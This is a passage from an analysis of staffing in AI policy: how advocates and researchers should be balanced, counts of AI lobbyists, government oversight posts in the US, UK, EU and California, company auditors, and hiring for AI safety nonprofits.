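In all four cases, the field would gain from having more advocates than Green-Lowe found. But in the fourth case, moving 30 people would raise output by only 4 per cent, and the disruption could easily cancel that gain. The split he found would be best only if research contributed about 3.6 times as much as advocacy. Nobody has measured these quantities, so there is little evidence for a precise target such as one to one.

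Both formulas also leave out most of the people who use research. Congressional staff, regulators, company policy teams, journalists and advocates in other countries read the same papers, and one paper can serve them all. Segerie, for example, uses one experiment on dangerous behaviour by leading AI models in every presentation he gives to policymakers. If the first formula counted these outside users as advocates whom the field does not have to employ, the best number of advocates would fall by one for every two outside users. With k at 0.01, about 247 such users would make the 2025 split the best one.

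That condition is hard to meet, since each of them would have to use the research as much as an advocate does and achieve as much with it. Reuse also weakens the case for hiring more researchers. If a hundred advocates can share one good study, the field can add many more advocates before it needs a second study.

### Does the field know what to ask for?

In both models, more output is always better, even though an advocate who helps pass a harmful law does damage, and a more persuasive advocate does more. Carrick Flynn gave this risk as his reason in 2017 for putting research first, and some of the field's funders shared his concern. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus even on whether speeding up AI development was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies.

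Green-Lowe (2025), in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, replies that the time for being so tentative has passed. He argues that it would clearly help to impose the modest requirement that a company satisfy someone besides its chief executive before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. That person could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a legally protected internal safety researcher. CAIP estimated that its own, stricter scheme would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. Green-Lowe thinks even a tiny reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would be worth more than that.

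This is a good argument against having no rules, but it does not settle what the rules should be. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), a position paper, warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval requirements could fail to make products safe while shutting small companies out of the market. It calls for research to make current proposals work. An audit requirement, for example, does little until someone works out what auditors should test. Green-Lowe responds to the concern about small companies by arguing that a developer that can spend a billion dollars on computing can afford a million for an audit. That holds for the largest developers, but smaller ones would need an exemption, and someone has to decide which developers qualify.

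Segerie argues that companies and governments are ignoring measures that experts already agree on. For example, laws still do not require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although specialists have recommended it for years and the US government's AI plan mentions it. Another paper would add little in such cases. But he still wants some research, including studies of which arguments persuade officials and what the EU AI Office should demand of companies. He mostly objects to research that continues after the main question has been answered.

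Part of the disagreement concerns AI risk itself. Segerie discusses the writer Dean Ball, who takes the prospect of superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty laws would lock in bad policy. Segerie believes there is roughly a 50 per cent chance of AI taking control from people, so he considers waiting far more dangerous than passing a poor law. Somebody who puts the chance at 1 per cent could accept every other step of his argument and still want more research first. Funders who disagree about the risk should therefore expect to disagree about the ratio.

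### Can anyone tell whether advocacy works?

Advocates get little reliable feedback. In two years CAIP held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. When a former staff member later asked whether this had made a difference, the answer was that they did not really know. Green-Lowe compares the uncertainty to that of any political campaign. He argues that some campaigns fail through bad luck, but that extra money and staff still improve the odds.

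Segerie accepts that the effects of advocacy are mostly hard to see. He cites experiments by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which talking to a canvasser on the doorstep for about ten minutes moved voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that one half-hour meeting with a busy official achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. The experiments involved voters, so they are only loosely relevant to ministers' advisers. If he is right, though, a very small group of advocates wastes much of its effort because it cannot repeat its meetings often enough. The next few advocates would then be worth more than the first few, which neither model allows for.

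The best available indicator of advocates' influence is the number of politicians who publicly discuss human-level AI or the loss of control over AI systems. By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress had done so, up from a handful in early 2023, with the number doubling about every five and a half months. AI systems also became far more capable and received heavy news coverage over those years, so the trend doesn't show how much advocates contributed. Individual cases are a little more informative. According to Segerie, one ControlAI employee working alone on the Canadian Parliament assembled a cross-party group of members who signed a public statement, and parliamentary hearings followed.

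The difficulty of telling whether advocacy works is a poor reason to prefer research, because research has the same problem. A think tank can count its papers and citations, but these counts don't show whether a paper changed a policy. Funders who reward visible output will tend to favour research even if advocacy achieves more.

### The risk of doing harm

Bad advocacy can make later attempts harder, whereas an unsuccessful paper wastes little beyond the author's time. Green-Lowe thinks ordinary courtesy removes most of this risk. He says about four hours of training is enough to stop people from using language that identifies them with one political party, and he recommends supporting only bills with sponsors from both parties.

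A reader of his essay replied that the problem had been partisan opposition, not good manners. According to the reader, advocates took technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and when it acted on some of them, Republicans turned against a cause that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe agreed that pushing for an executive order that only one party supported had been careless, but he doubted that the opposition would last. The 2026 count suggests he was at least partly right, since 18 of the 39 members were Republicans and 21 were Democrats.

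Failed bills can also do harm. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued that when even California did not enact a fairly modest safety bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for such laws was weak. Green-Lowe answers that companies would have fought the bill whenever it appeared. Bills are public for months before they become law, and Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, so the industry was bound to notice. Waiting would help only if advocates improved in the meantime, and he thinks they improve mainly by practising. He suggests that beginners start with less controversial measures or in state politics.

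CAIP's own history shows how quick expansion can go wrong. People familiar with its funding later said that it had hired too fast, put some staff in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early. Green-Lowe's proposal to double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group would risk repeating these mistakes elsewhere. He suggests precautions such as multi-year grants, so that experienced people with families can afford to join, and professional recruiters, who charge about 20 per cent of a new employee's salary. CAIP had neither, and took all of 2024 to hire its team of ten.

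### Should researchers do the advocacy?

GovAI's researchers do their own policy engagement, which is an alternative to hiring more advocates. Officials can put detailed questions to the person who did the work, and the researcher learns what officials need before choosing the next project. The arrangement also protects GovAI's reputation as an honest broker. Segerie says he shares this concern about reputation, because CeSIA gets into some diplomatic meetings partly by not looking like a campaign group. He thinks a mature field needs both kinds of organisation.

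Green-Lowe doubts that part-time advocacy achieves much. Someone who visits Congress a few times a year gets little practice and has no time to maintain relationships. Part-time work is also too small to justify an office near the Capitol or a subscription to a service that lists hundreds of congressional staff by committee. He suspects that many researchers overestimate their influence and suggests they ask themselves which officials they spoke to in the past month and what those officials will now do differently.

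Both arrangements can work because they suit different tasks. Researchers are better at helping an agency write a testing standard, but they can't follow a bill through committee while also finishing a paper. An organisation that mostly advises agencies may need few specialist advocates, while one that tries to pass legislation will need several.

Moving researchers into advocacy permanently is a bigger step. The models treat people as interchangeable, but Green-Lowe himself describes the best advocates as extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and says such people are uncommon among researchers. If those who switch are only half as effective as existing advocates, then in the first model, with k at 0.01, the field should move 95 researchers instead of 123, and the gain drops from 90 per cent to 27 per cent. The move would still be worth making, but retraining costs would take up a larger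 share of the gain.

Recruiting from politics avoids this loss. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions unpublished data that point to a strong need for experienced political operators. A few months' training would not give a governance researcher that experience. Outside recruits would have to learn about AI, but they would arrive with contacts and a sense of timing. To reach one advocate per researcher without moving researchers into advocacy, the United States would have needed about 147 more advocates than Green-Lowe counted.

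Researchers who want to switch to advocacy may still do well in a team with colleagues who know the institutions. Segerie reports that more people with technical backgrounds are joining advocacy organisations, and that they are often productive in such teams.

### How many lobbyists work on AI

The number of advocates the field needs also depends on who else is talking to officials. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, used federal lobbying disclosures to count the people who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. There were 3,570, up from 1,332 in 2022, and they made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

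Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs. Of the 6,110 pairs, 82 per cent involved companies or their trade associations. The other 18 per cent involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and similar bodies, most of which have no particular interest in the risks of advanced AI.

These totals are not comparable with Green-Lowe's 55.75, which measures full-time work. A lobbyist for a hospital association who raises AI once a year counts as one of the 3,570. If those 3,570 lobbyists spent an average of a tenth of their time on AI, they would amount to 357 full-time lobbyists, still more than six times his figure. Disclosures do not record hours, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

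More recent figures cover only a few companies. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Green-Lowe's count of 299 covered a different set of companies, so the two numbers don't show a trend. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that spending rose in the third quarter as both parties became more critical of the industry.

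Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in that quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the larger groups that campaign for AI rules, spent less than half that, $2.81 million, between April 2024 and January 2026, according to the website Legis1.

Europe has a similar imbalance. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, according to figures Segerie cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. By 2025 the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists worked on the EU's digital laws, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

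Even if every researcher in Green-Lowe's count moved into advocacy, nonprofits would fall far short of these numbers. They can try to have enough people to cover the main committees and agencies where decisions are made. Beyond that, an outnumbered group depends more on officials trusting what it tells them, and good research helps to earn that trust.

Company lobbyists also don't all work against AI safety advocates. Most would have their jobs without any AI safety debate, because their employers care about taxes, copyright, privacy and electricity. In 2024 some lobbyists at one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on issues that included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy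 fights* (2026). Tanglis and O'Grady sorted lobbyists by client and industry, not by what they asked for, so their count cannot show how many of the 3,570 wanted stricter rules for advanced AI.

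## What legislatures, regulators and AI companies need staff for

Advocates and lobbyists achieve little unless someone in government has time to hear them, check their claims and turn their proposals into rules. Officials then have to enforce those rules, and staff at each AI company have to comply with them. Few people in government do this work full time for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The main federal testing centre's budget would pay for perhaps 33 people, and California planned ten posts to carry out its frontier AI law. Some of these jobs are for researchers, but many are for lawyers, investigators, analysts, standards negotiators and people who brief decision-makers.

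### Congress

Policy staff in Congress work either for one member or for a committee. Personal staff advise their member on which bills to sponsor, how to vote and what to say. Committee staff draft and amend bills, prepare hearings and run investigations. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, who write briefings that personal staff adapt to their member's priorities.

According to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026), no House member appeared in October 2026 to have anyone on their own staff who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, was about to become the first. He was recruiting a fellow with expertise in AI, policy research or national security for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Other offices have a designated person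 for AI, he said, but "it's one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle".

A House member can employ only 18 permanent staff, who also answer constituents, deal with the press and manage the diary, so a full-time AI post takes up a good part of the office's capacity. Moran had a particular reason to create one, because none of his committees handles the main AI bills, and the one with a team of technology staff, the select committee on China, cannot send bills to the House floor. Other members were expected to follow him. Some offices also host fellows paid by outside organisations, so a count of members' own hires misses some of the people available to them.

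House committees lost nearly half their staff between 1992 and 2023, going from a peak of 2,233 to 1,170, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Most of the drop came in a single year. Republicans had promised before the 1994 election to cut committee staff by a third, and when they won they cut it from 1,947 to 1,258, and it has never recovered.

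Lenhart, who worked in Congress from 2020 to 2023, describes how a well-staffed House antitrust subcommittee spent 16 months investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. It received nearly 1.3 million documents, took submissions from 60 antitrust experts and interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees. When the companies' chief executives testified in July 2020, the detail of the questions surprised them. A similar inquiry into how AI companies test their models would need investigators and lawyers as well as someone who understands the tests.

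Lenhart blames the staff shortage for shallow investigations and for bills that lobbyists heavily influence or even write. Party conflict and the power of House leaders probably contribute too, and she notes that the 1995 cuts moved power from committees to the Speaker. Her figures show that a committee wanting an AI specialist has to fit the post into a much smaller staff than it had a generation ago. They cover every subject and stop in 2023, so they do not show how many committee staff now work on AI.

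The timing of hiring matters as much as the number of posts. The majority party hires most committee staff, so when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, they will choose most of its few AI experts over a short period. Many Republican committee staff will be looking for other work at the same time. A candidate who finishes a training programme in the summer may find most of these posts already filled.

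### The federal executive

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main office for testing advanced models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and focused it more on national security. According to NIST (2026), its aims include tracking competition with China, supporting the secure use of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. CAISI also represents American interests abroad against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome, which requires negotiators more than engineers.

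The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to properly do all the tasks that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives it. IFP found that CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The President requested $27 million for 2027.

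The estimate can be converted into a number of staff. IFP assumes that each person costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200 and a share of NIST's running costs. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, then 18 per cent of the new total for contractors and computing. Each dollar of staff costs therefore requires a budget of about $1.30, and a million dollars pays for just over two people for a year.

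| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Funding in 2026 | 33 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of the need | 185 |

These figures are estimates, not headcounts. CAISI may pay less than IFP assumes or spend a different share on computing, and IFP's single salary figure is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. But the gap between the first and last rows is so wide that errors of this kind would not close it.

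IFP wants a larger CAISI, so its estimate deserves some caution, but politicians have reached similar conclusions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At a hearing in January, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

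IFP divides CAISI's tasks into four groups. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, running tests and monitoring the field $13.7 million, and bringing outside experts into government $3.5 million. The fourth group, which is largely policy engagement, covers distributing findings, working on international standards and coordinating with industry. It would cost $10.2 million, about a fifth of the total, and employ about 29 people at IFP's cost per person. IFP also allows for leaders, briefers and operations staff, with one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. CAISI could operate with proportionally fewer support staff than a think tank, partly because NIST already handles much of the administration.

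In March, Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that CAISI had invited AI experts to express interest in working there. But its role then became less certain. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. The office also noted that an executive order of 2 June had given tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency that protects critical infrastructure. If testing moves to security agencies, more of the jobs will require clearances.

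The White House's science office is small for its influence. It has a budget of $8 million, unchanged since 2025, according to a hearing document from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). In 2025 it had 24 full-time equivalent staff to cover all of science and technology.

The wider federal government cut its technology staff in 2025 and then began recruiting again. In March the administration closed 18F, a team that built and repaired software for other agencies. Across all occupations, about 317,000 employees left during 2025 and 68,000 joined, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. In December the administration announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence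 in government, says OPM has enlisted Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI to hold speaker events and job fairs and to mentor recruits. The group fears that the recruits will help to cut public services. Most such posts involve building or using technology inside agencies, so they add little to the number of people overseeing AI developers, though they could give some technologists their first experience of government.

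### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, studies safeguards and advises ministers. It cannot block a model or fine a company, so it needs evaluators and policy advisers more than enforcement lawyers. In 2025 it advertised a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. IFP, which used the institute's staffing as one of its benchmarks, calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AI testing as a share of the government budget.

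The work of testing a model does not grow with the size of a country's budget, so the absolute figures are more useful than that comparison, which makes CAISI look poorly funded. The institute had several times CAISI's money for a similar job and enough staff to test several models at once.

The EU AI Office has legal powers that neither testing body has. Under the AI Act it can evaluate general-purpose models, require changes and demand documents from the companies that provide them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine these companies. A single case might need an engineer to examine the model, a lawyer to prove the breach, an economist to help set the fine and a case manager to keep to the deadlines.

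When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists. In 2025 the office had more than 125, according to its website. The office also promotes AI research, robotics and the use of AI in industry. Only some of its staff supervise advanced models, so the total is not directly comparable with the number of technical staff at the UK institute.

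### From a legal duty to ten posts in California

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, creates jobs by requiring AI developers to publish and report safety information. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

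The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have sent all incident reports to the Attorney General, who runs the state's Department of Justice. The department would have had to build a reporting system, review reports, publish an annual summary, investigate and sue. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations put the need at eight posts for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. The expected cost was about $2 million a year after the first year. The department said it would need new money to implement the bill.

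Legislators then amended the bill to move incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The Attorney General kept the power to seek civil penalties in court. The emergency office's costs never appeared in the estimates legislators saw because the amendments came late (California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda*, 2026). The governor's budget for the year starting in July 2026 requested money for both offices.

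| Office | Main duty | Posts requested | Cost in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries | 2 | $618,000 |
| Department of Justice | Enforce the law | 8 | $2.2 million |

The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests unchanged.

The Department of Justice still asked for eight posts after another office had taken over the reporting system. Enforcement may always have been most of the work, or the department may have reused its earlier estimate. The total rose from eight posts to ten, so the first estimate was too low. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before the budget year in which these posts would start, so existing staff had to do the work or it had to wait.

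Two people at the emergency office can probably keep up with the paperwork. If six developers each send a summary every three months, the office receives 24 a year, plus any incident reports. Checking the summaries' accuracy is much harder, because it may require access to the models and people able to test them. None of the four occupations in the original estimate is an AI evaluator, although an analyst or consultant might have the skills. California may therefore depend on federal testers, outside experts or whistleblowers to learn when a summary is wrong.

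These numbers are typical of state legislation. The same budget request included four posts to enforce a separate law on AI transparency and two to write a guide to AI and cybersecurity. Together, the three laws create 16 posts in departments that employ about 8,000 people. A training programme for jobs like these would need only a handful of graduates, mostly people already qualified as lawyers or analysts.

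New York has given the oversight of frontier developers to its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026), the department's acting head told legislators that it had tripled the number of staff supervising virtual currency firms while she led that work. It also increased the staff of its insurance fraud bureau by 28 per cent in six months. These increases suggest that a regulator with established hiring and examination procedures can grow quickly, but the department could recruit from a large financial industry. Fewer people have worked on frontier AI, and most of them work for the companies that the department's new office will oversee.

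### AI companies and their auditors

New rules also create work inside companies. To comply with SB 53, a developer needs people who can describe its technical practice in a public framework, collect test results before a launch, decide whether an event is a reportable incident and file any report on time. Engineers supply much of the information, but programme managers, lawyers and policy staff coordinate it. A company with several models under development may need someone to do this all year.

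A voluntary accord on the safety of advanced AI added to the demand for staff in 2026. Six companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

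The accord suggests a need for several kinds of staff. An internal team needs people to test models and check safeguards, a manager who can get information from other departments, and someone to explain the findings to the board. An auditor needs technical testers, people experienced in checking that an organisation follows its own procedures, and writers who can state a finding precisely. Both sides need lawyers to agree on what the auditor may see and publish. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the White House task force also told the companies to disclose incidents, so someone has to be on call to investigate them.

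It is unclear how many people this will employ. Several of the companies already had safety teams and could meet the first requirement by renaming an existing group. The accord is also nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditors are more likely to need new staff. If each company's auditor assigned five people, the six audits would require 30 people, about as many as CAISI's 2026 budget would support.

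State law may make this demand last longer. Illinois has become the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies, a consulting firm in Washington. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law relies on disclosure. An audit requirement moves much of the checking from government staff to private firms, but the state still needs staff who can tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

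Companies, auditors and governments will recruit many of the same people. A tester who leaves CAISI for an audit firm still contributes to oversight, but the government loses some of its ability to judge the firm's work. So the number of people hired to meet the accord's deadlines would be a poor measure of whether oversight had improved.

### What narrows the pool

Pay restricts public hiring most severely for technical staff. IFP's estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP says CAISI will have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more, using special rules for scientific posts or for jobs outside the normal hiring system. A Senate bill would extend through 2035 NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Most of the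 UK institute's offers in 2025 were between £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills.

The pay gap is smaller for policy staff. The top salary IAPS advertised for its policy director is below the federal maximum, so a senior person at a nonprofit would not necessarily lose money by joining an agency. Junior analysts start much lower on the federal scale, and AI companies can pay policy staff more than agencies or nonprofits can. Still, an agency that cannot find policy staff should look at its other requirements before blaming pay.

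Citizenship rules exclude many candidates. Most US federal agencies may hire only American citizens for permanent posts, with few exceptions. The EU normally requires its staff to be citizens of a member state and to know two of its official languages. British rules are looser, and the UK institute has encouraged people of any nationality to apply. But it prefers candidates who can pass a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires several years' residence in the UK. An Indian engineer living in London might therefore have a chance at the British institute but almost none at CAISI or the AI Office.

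Security clearance requirements reduce the pool of candidates further and delay start dates. Investigators check a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and a top-secret clearance can take many months. Clearance matters most for work on classified threats, such as the use of AI in biological weapons. An agency can avoid some of the delay by keeping unclassified work separate, so that new staff can do it while they wait.

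Formal credentials matter more in enforcement than in advice. California's attorneys must be licensed to practise law, and the EU's higher grades of contract staff need a university degree. A self-taught AI expert who impresses a think tank might not qualify for either role. Moran's advertisement was more flexible, since applicants could have a background in AI, policy research or national security.

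Most of these jobs also require living in or near Washington, Brussels or London, and relocating is riskier when the job may not last. A committee aide can lose their job when the majority changes, and the federal cuts of 2025 showed that agency jobs are less secure than many applicants assumed.

Agencies that hire slowly lose candidates who have other offers. The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2023, and in January 2025 the administration set a target of under 80 days. Even at that speed, an agency that advertised a post on the day of the December meeting would not fill it until late February. That is nearly two months after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors, and the same candidates may be choosing between the agency post and an auditing job.

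Cooling-off periods stop officials from joining the companies they regulated for some time after they leave. They can protect a regulator's independence, but they also deter people who expect to return to industry. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* cites evidence that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more favourable to industry in their last year in office. Other studies find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average. The evidence does not favour one rule for every post, and a long ban is easier to justify for someone who decides penalties than for a junior analyst.

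Regulators that cannot hire enough people often turn to outside advisers. Expert panels are quick and cheap to set up, but their members may have interests of their own. Only four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Von Knebel argues that understaffed regulators also depend more on information from the companies they oversee. A few well-qualified permanent staff can reduce that dependence by knowing which questions to ask and recognising incomplete answers.

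## Whom to recruit: knowledge of AI safety or professional experience

Public bodies have to reject some good candidates because of citizenship or clearance rules. Nonprofits are freer to choose, and people in the field disagree about whether they should favour knowledge of AI safety or professional experience. Suppose a think tank with 20 staff needs a programme director. One candidate is 25, has run a university AI safety group and knows dozens of people in the field. The other has managed programmes at a large charity for 15 years and began reading about AI risk last winter. The younger candidate would need help with budgets, contracts and difficult colleagues, while the older one would need help deciding which programmes are worth running.

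People in the field would say that the older candidate lacks context. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, an article from April 2025, explains that context includes knowing what the main organisations do and how each expects to reduce risk, understanding concepts such as expected value, and being familiar with the field's thinkers, opponents and history. The article describes a skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, failed in the first round and did not understand why until they attended an effective altruism conference.

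Context differs from mission alignment, which means sharing an organisation's aims. A reader who works in public affairs explained the difference in a reply to Emily Marais's *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026). The reader understood their employer's product and knew everyone involved with it, but did not think much of the product and would leave for a better job.

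Employers want staff who share their mission partly because they want people to stay. 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently. Here's what you need to know* points out that nonprofits pay less than companies, so they look for people who care about the work. Staff at small organisations can also gain decision-making power quickly, which is a problem if they reject the strategy. But a newcomer can be committed without knowing the field's vocabulary, and interviews with employers suggest that some hiring managers mistake knowing the vocabulary for commitment. The managers who spoke to BlueDot Impact would accept someone without years in AI safety if they had a strong record on similar projects elsewhere and could explain why the work mattered to them.

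### Research fellowships as a filter

According to an argument that has circulated since 2025, the field's training causes part of the dilemma. Most fellowships train researchers and accept fewer than 5 per cent of applicants, so someone at the 94th percentile for research would be rejected even if they were at the 99th percentile for government work. Those who get in are encouraged and tend to stay, while many of the others conclude that there is no place for them. When employers later need policy staff and managers, they choose from the people who stayed, and so fill these roles with people whose best skill is something else.

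Selecting people for policy work by their research ability does less harm the more strongly the two abilities are correlated. Suppose a fellowship picks the top 5 per cent of applicants by research ability, and both abilities follow a normal distribution. If the correlation is 0.5, the average fellow would be at about the 85th percentile for policy ability, compared with about the 98th if the fellowship had selected for policy ability directly. If the correlation is 0.8, the average fellow would be at about the 95th percentile, so selecting by research ability would do little harm. The true correlation is unknown, and real fellowships measure ability much less accurately than this example assumes.

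The filter may also affect how employers see candidates. The argument's main example is two applicants for a senior job managing people. Applicant A went through the MATS fellowship, became an AI safety researcher and was promoted to research manager. Applicant B has an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. B may give a tenth of their income to charity, write on the field's forums and start a local group. Many employers would still consider A more committed, although A's fellowship was an ordinary step in a research career.

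One hiring manager replied that, if forced to choose, they would take A, the technical candidate. They had trained technical people to be adequate managers before, but doubted they could give B enough technical understanding to set priorities well. A former civil servant agreed, arguing that people can learn to lead on the job by taking on gradually larger responsibilities and getting feedback, whereas mathematics takes years of study that an employer cannot provide. The civil servant had once taught technical skills to non-technical staff at a nonprofit, and all of them dropped out.

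These are two people's experiences, and they concern jobs that need technical judgement. Someone who manages machine learning researchers has to decide which experiments deserve time and computing power, which isn't part of a communications director's or congressional lobbyist's job. The manager's claim was also modest, since an adequate manager may not be good enough for a senior post. In the interviews with employers, one person described an organisation where people without an operations background ran operations as if it were research, and colleagues had to correct the results. Another described researchers who had become managers out of duty and were using courses and AI tools to learn how to lead people.

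The hiring manager also gave some evidence for the filter. They could think of four people they had hired who looked less committed than either A or B, and thought they might well have missed two or three of these if the person reading the CVs had not recognised what made them stand out. They said that everyone in the field knows what doing well at MATS means, but few know what it means to do well at a county health department.

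### Hard and soft operations

In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, Kairos and Constellation would hire outsiders for what they call "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources. They want people who know the field for "soft ops", their term for programme management, talent management and general project work.

Few people dispute that outsiders can do hard ops, such as payroll and tax. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide, says that chief operating officers nearly always delegate these tasks to staff or outside consultants. The officers work out how the organisation functions, decide how to improve it and carry out the changes. One expert compared the job to strategy consulting, which suggests that people from other sectors can also do much of the senior operations work.

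The claim about soft ops is more controversial. Someone who does this work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects argued that a good manager can learn a new field well enough in two or three weeks, and that management skills are much harder to teach. One of the organisers behind the Kairos and Constellation announcement replied that a programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week, and that people without a good understanding of AI safety tend to get them wrong. In the organiser's experience, gaining that understanding can take months and often never happens. The organiser expected exceptions at larger employers such as Coefficient Giving, where jobs are more specialised.

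The two sides may be describing different parts of the same job. For example, a manager who knows nothing about AI can run a course for government officials by keeping to the budget, having rooms and speakers ready, and hiring an expert to write the material. But deciding whether officials need the course, and which of them to invite, takes knowledge of the field. A large organisation can give these tasks to different people, but a small one often cannot. 80,000 Hours describes lawyers who ran conferences and accountants who met applicants at job fairs.

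*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* divides the jobs differently. It argues that context matters less in jobs such as operations, communications and information security than in field-building, big-picture policy work, management and raising money from the field's own funders. An employer can avoid the disagreement over labels by writing down the decisions the new hire will make alone in the first six months. If most of them concern money, contracts or logistics, there is little reason to reject outsiders.

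### Weeks or months to learn the field

In the interviews with employers, several people said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks. Professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to manage its relations with other institutions. The new employee learned the background in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

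This is one success among very few interviews, and a sceptic who had run a national AI safety group doubted that anyone could learn so quickly without a great deal of individual mentoring. The sceptic suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards, and argued that newcomers can summarise the main schools of thought in a few bullet points and wrongly believe that they understand them. The sceptic admitted having made this mistake and having managed few people.

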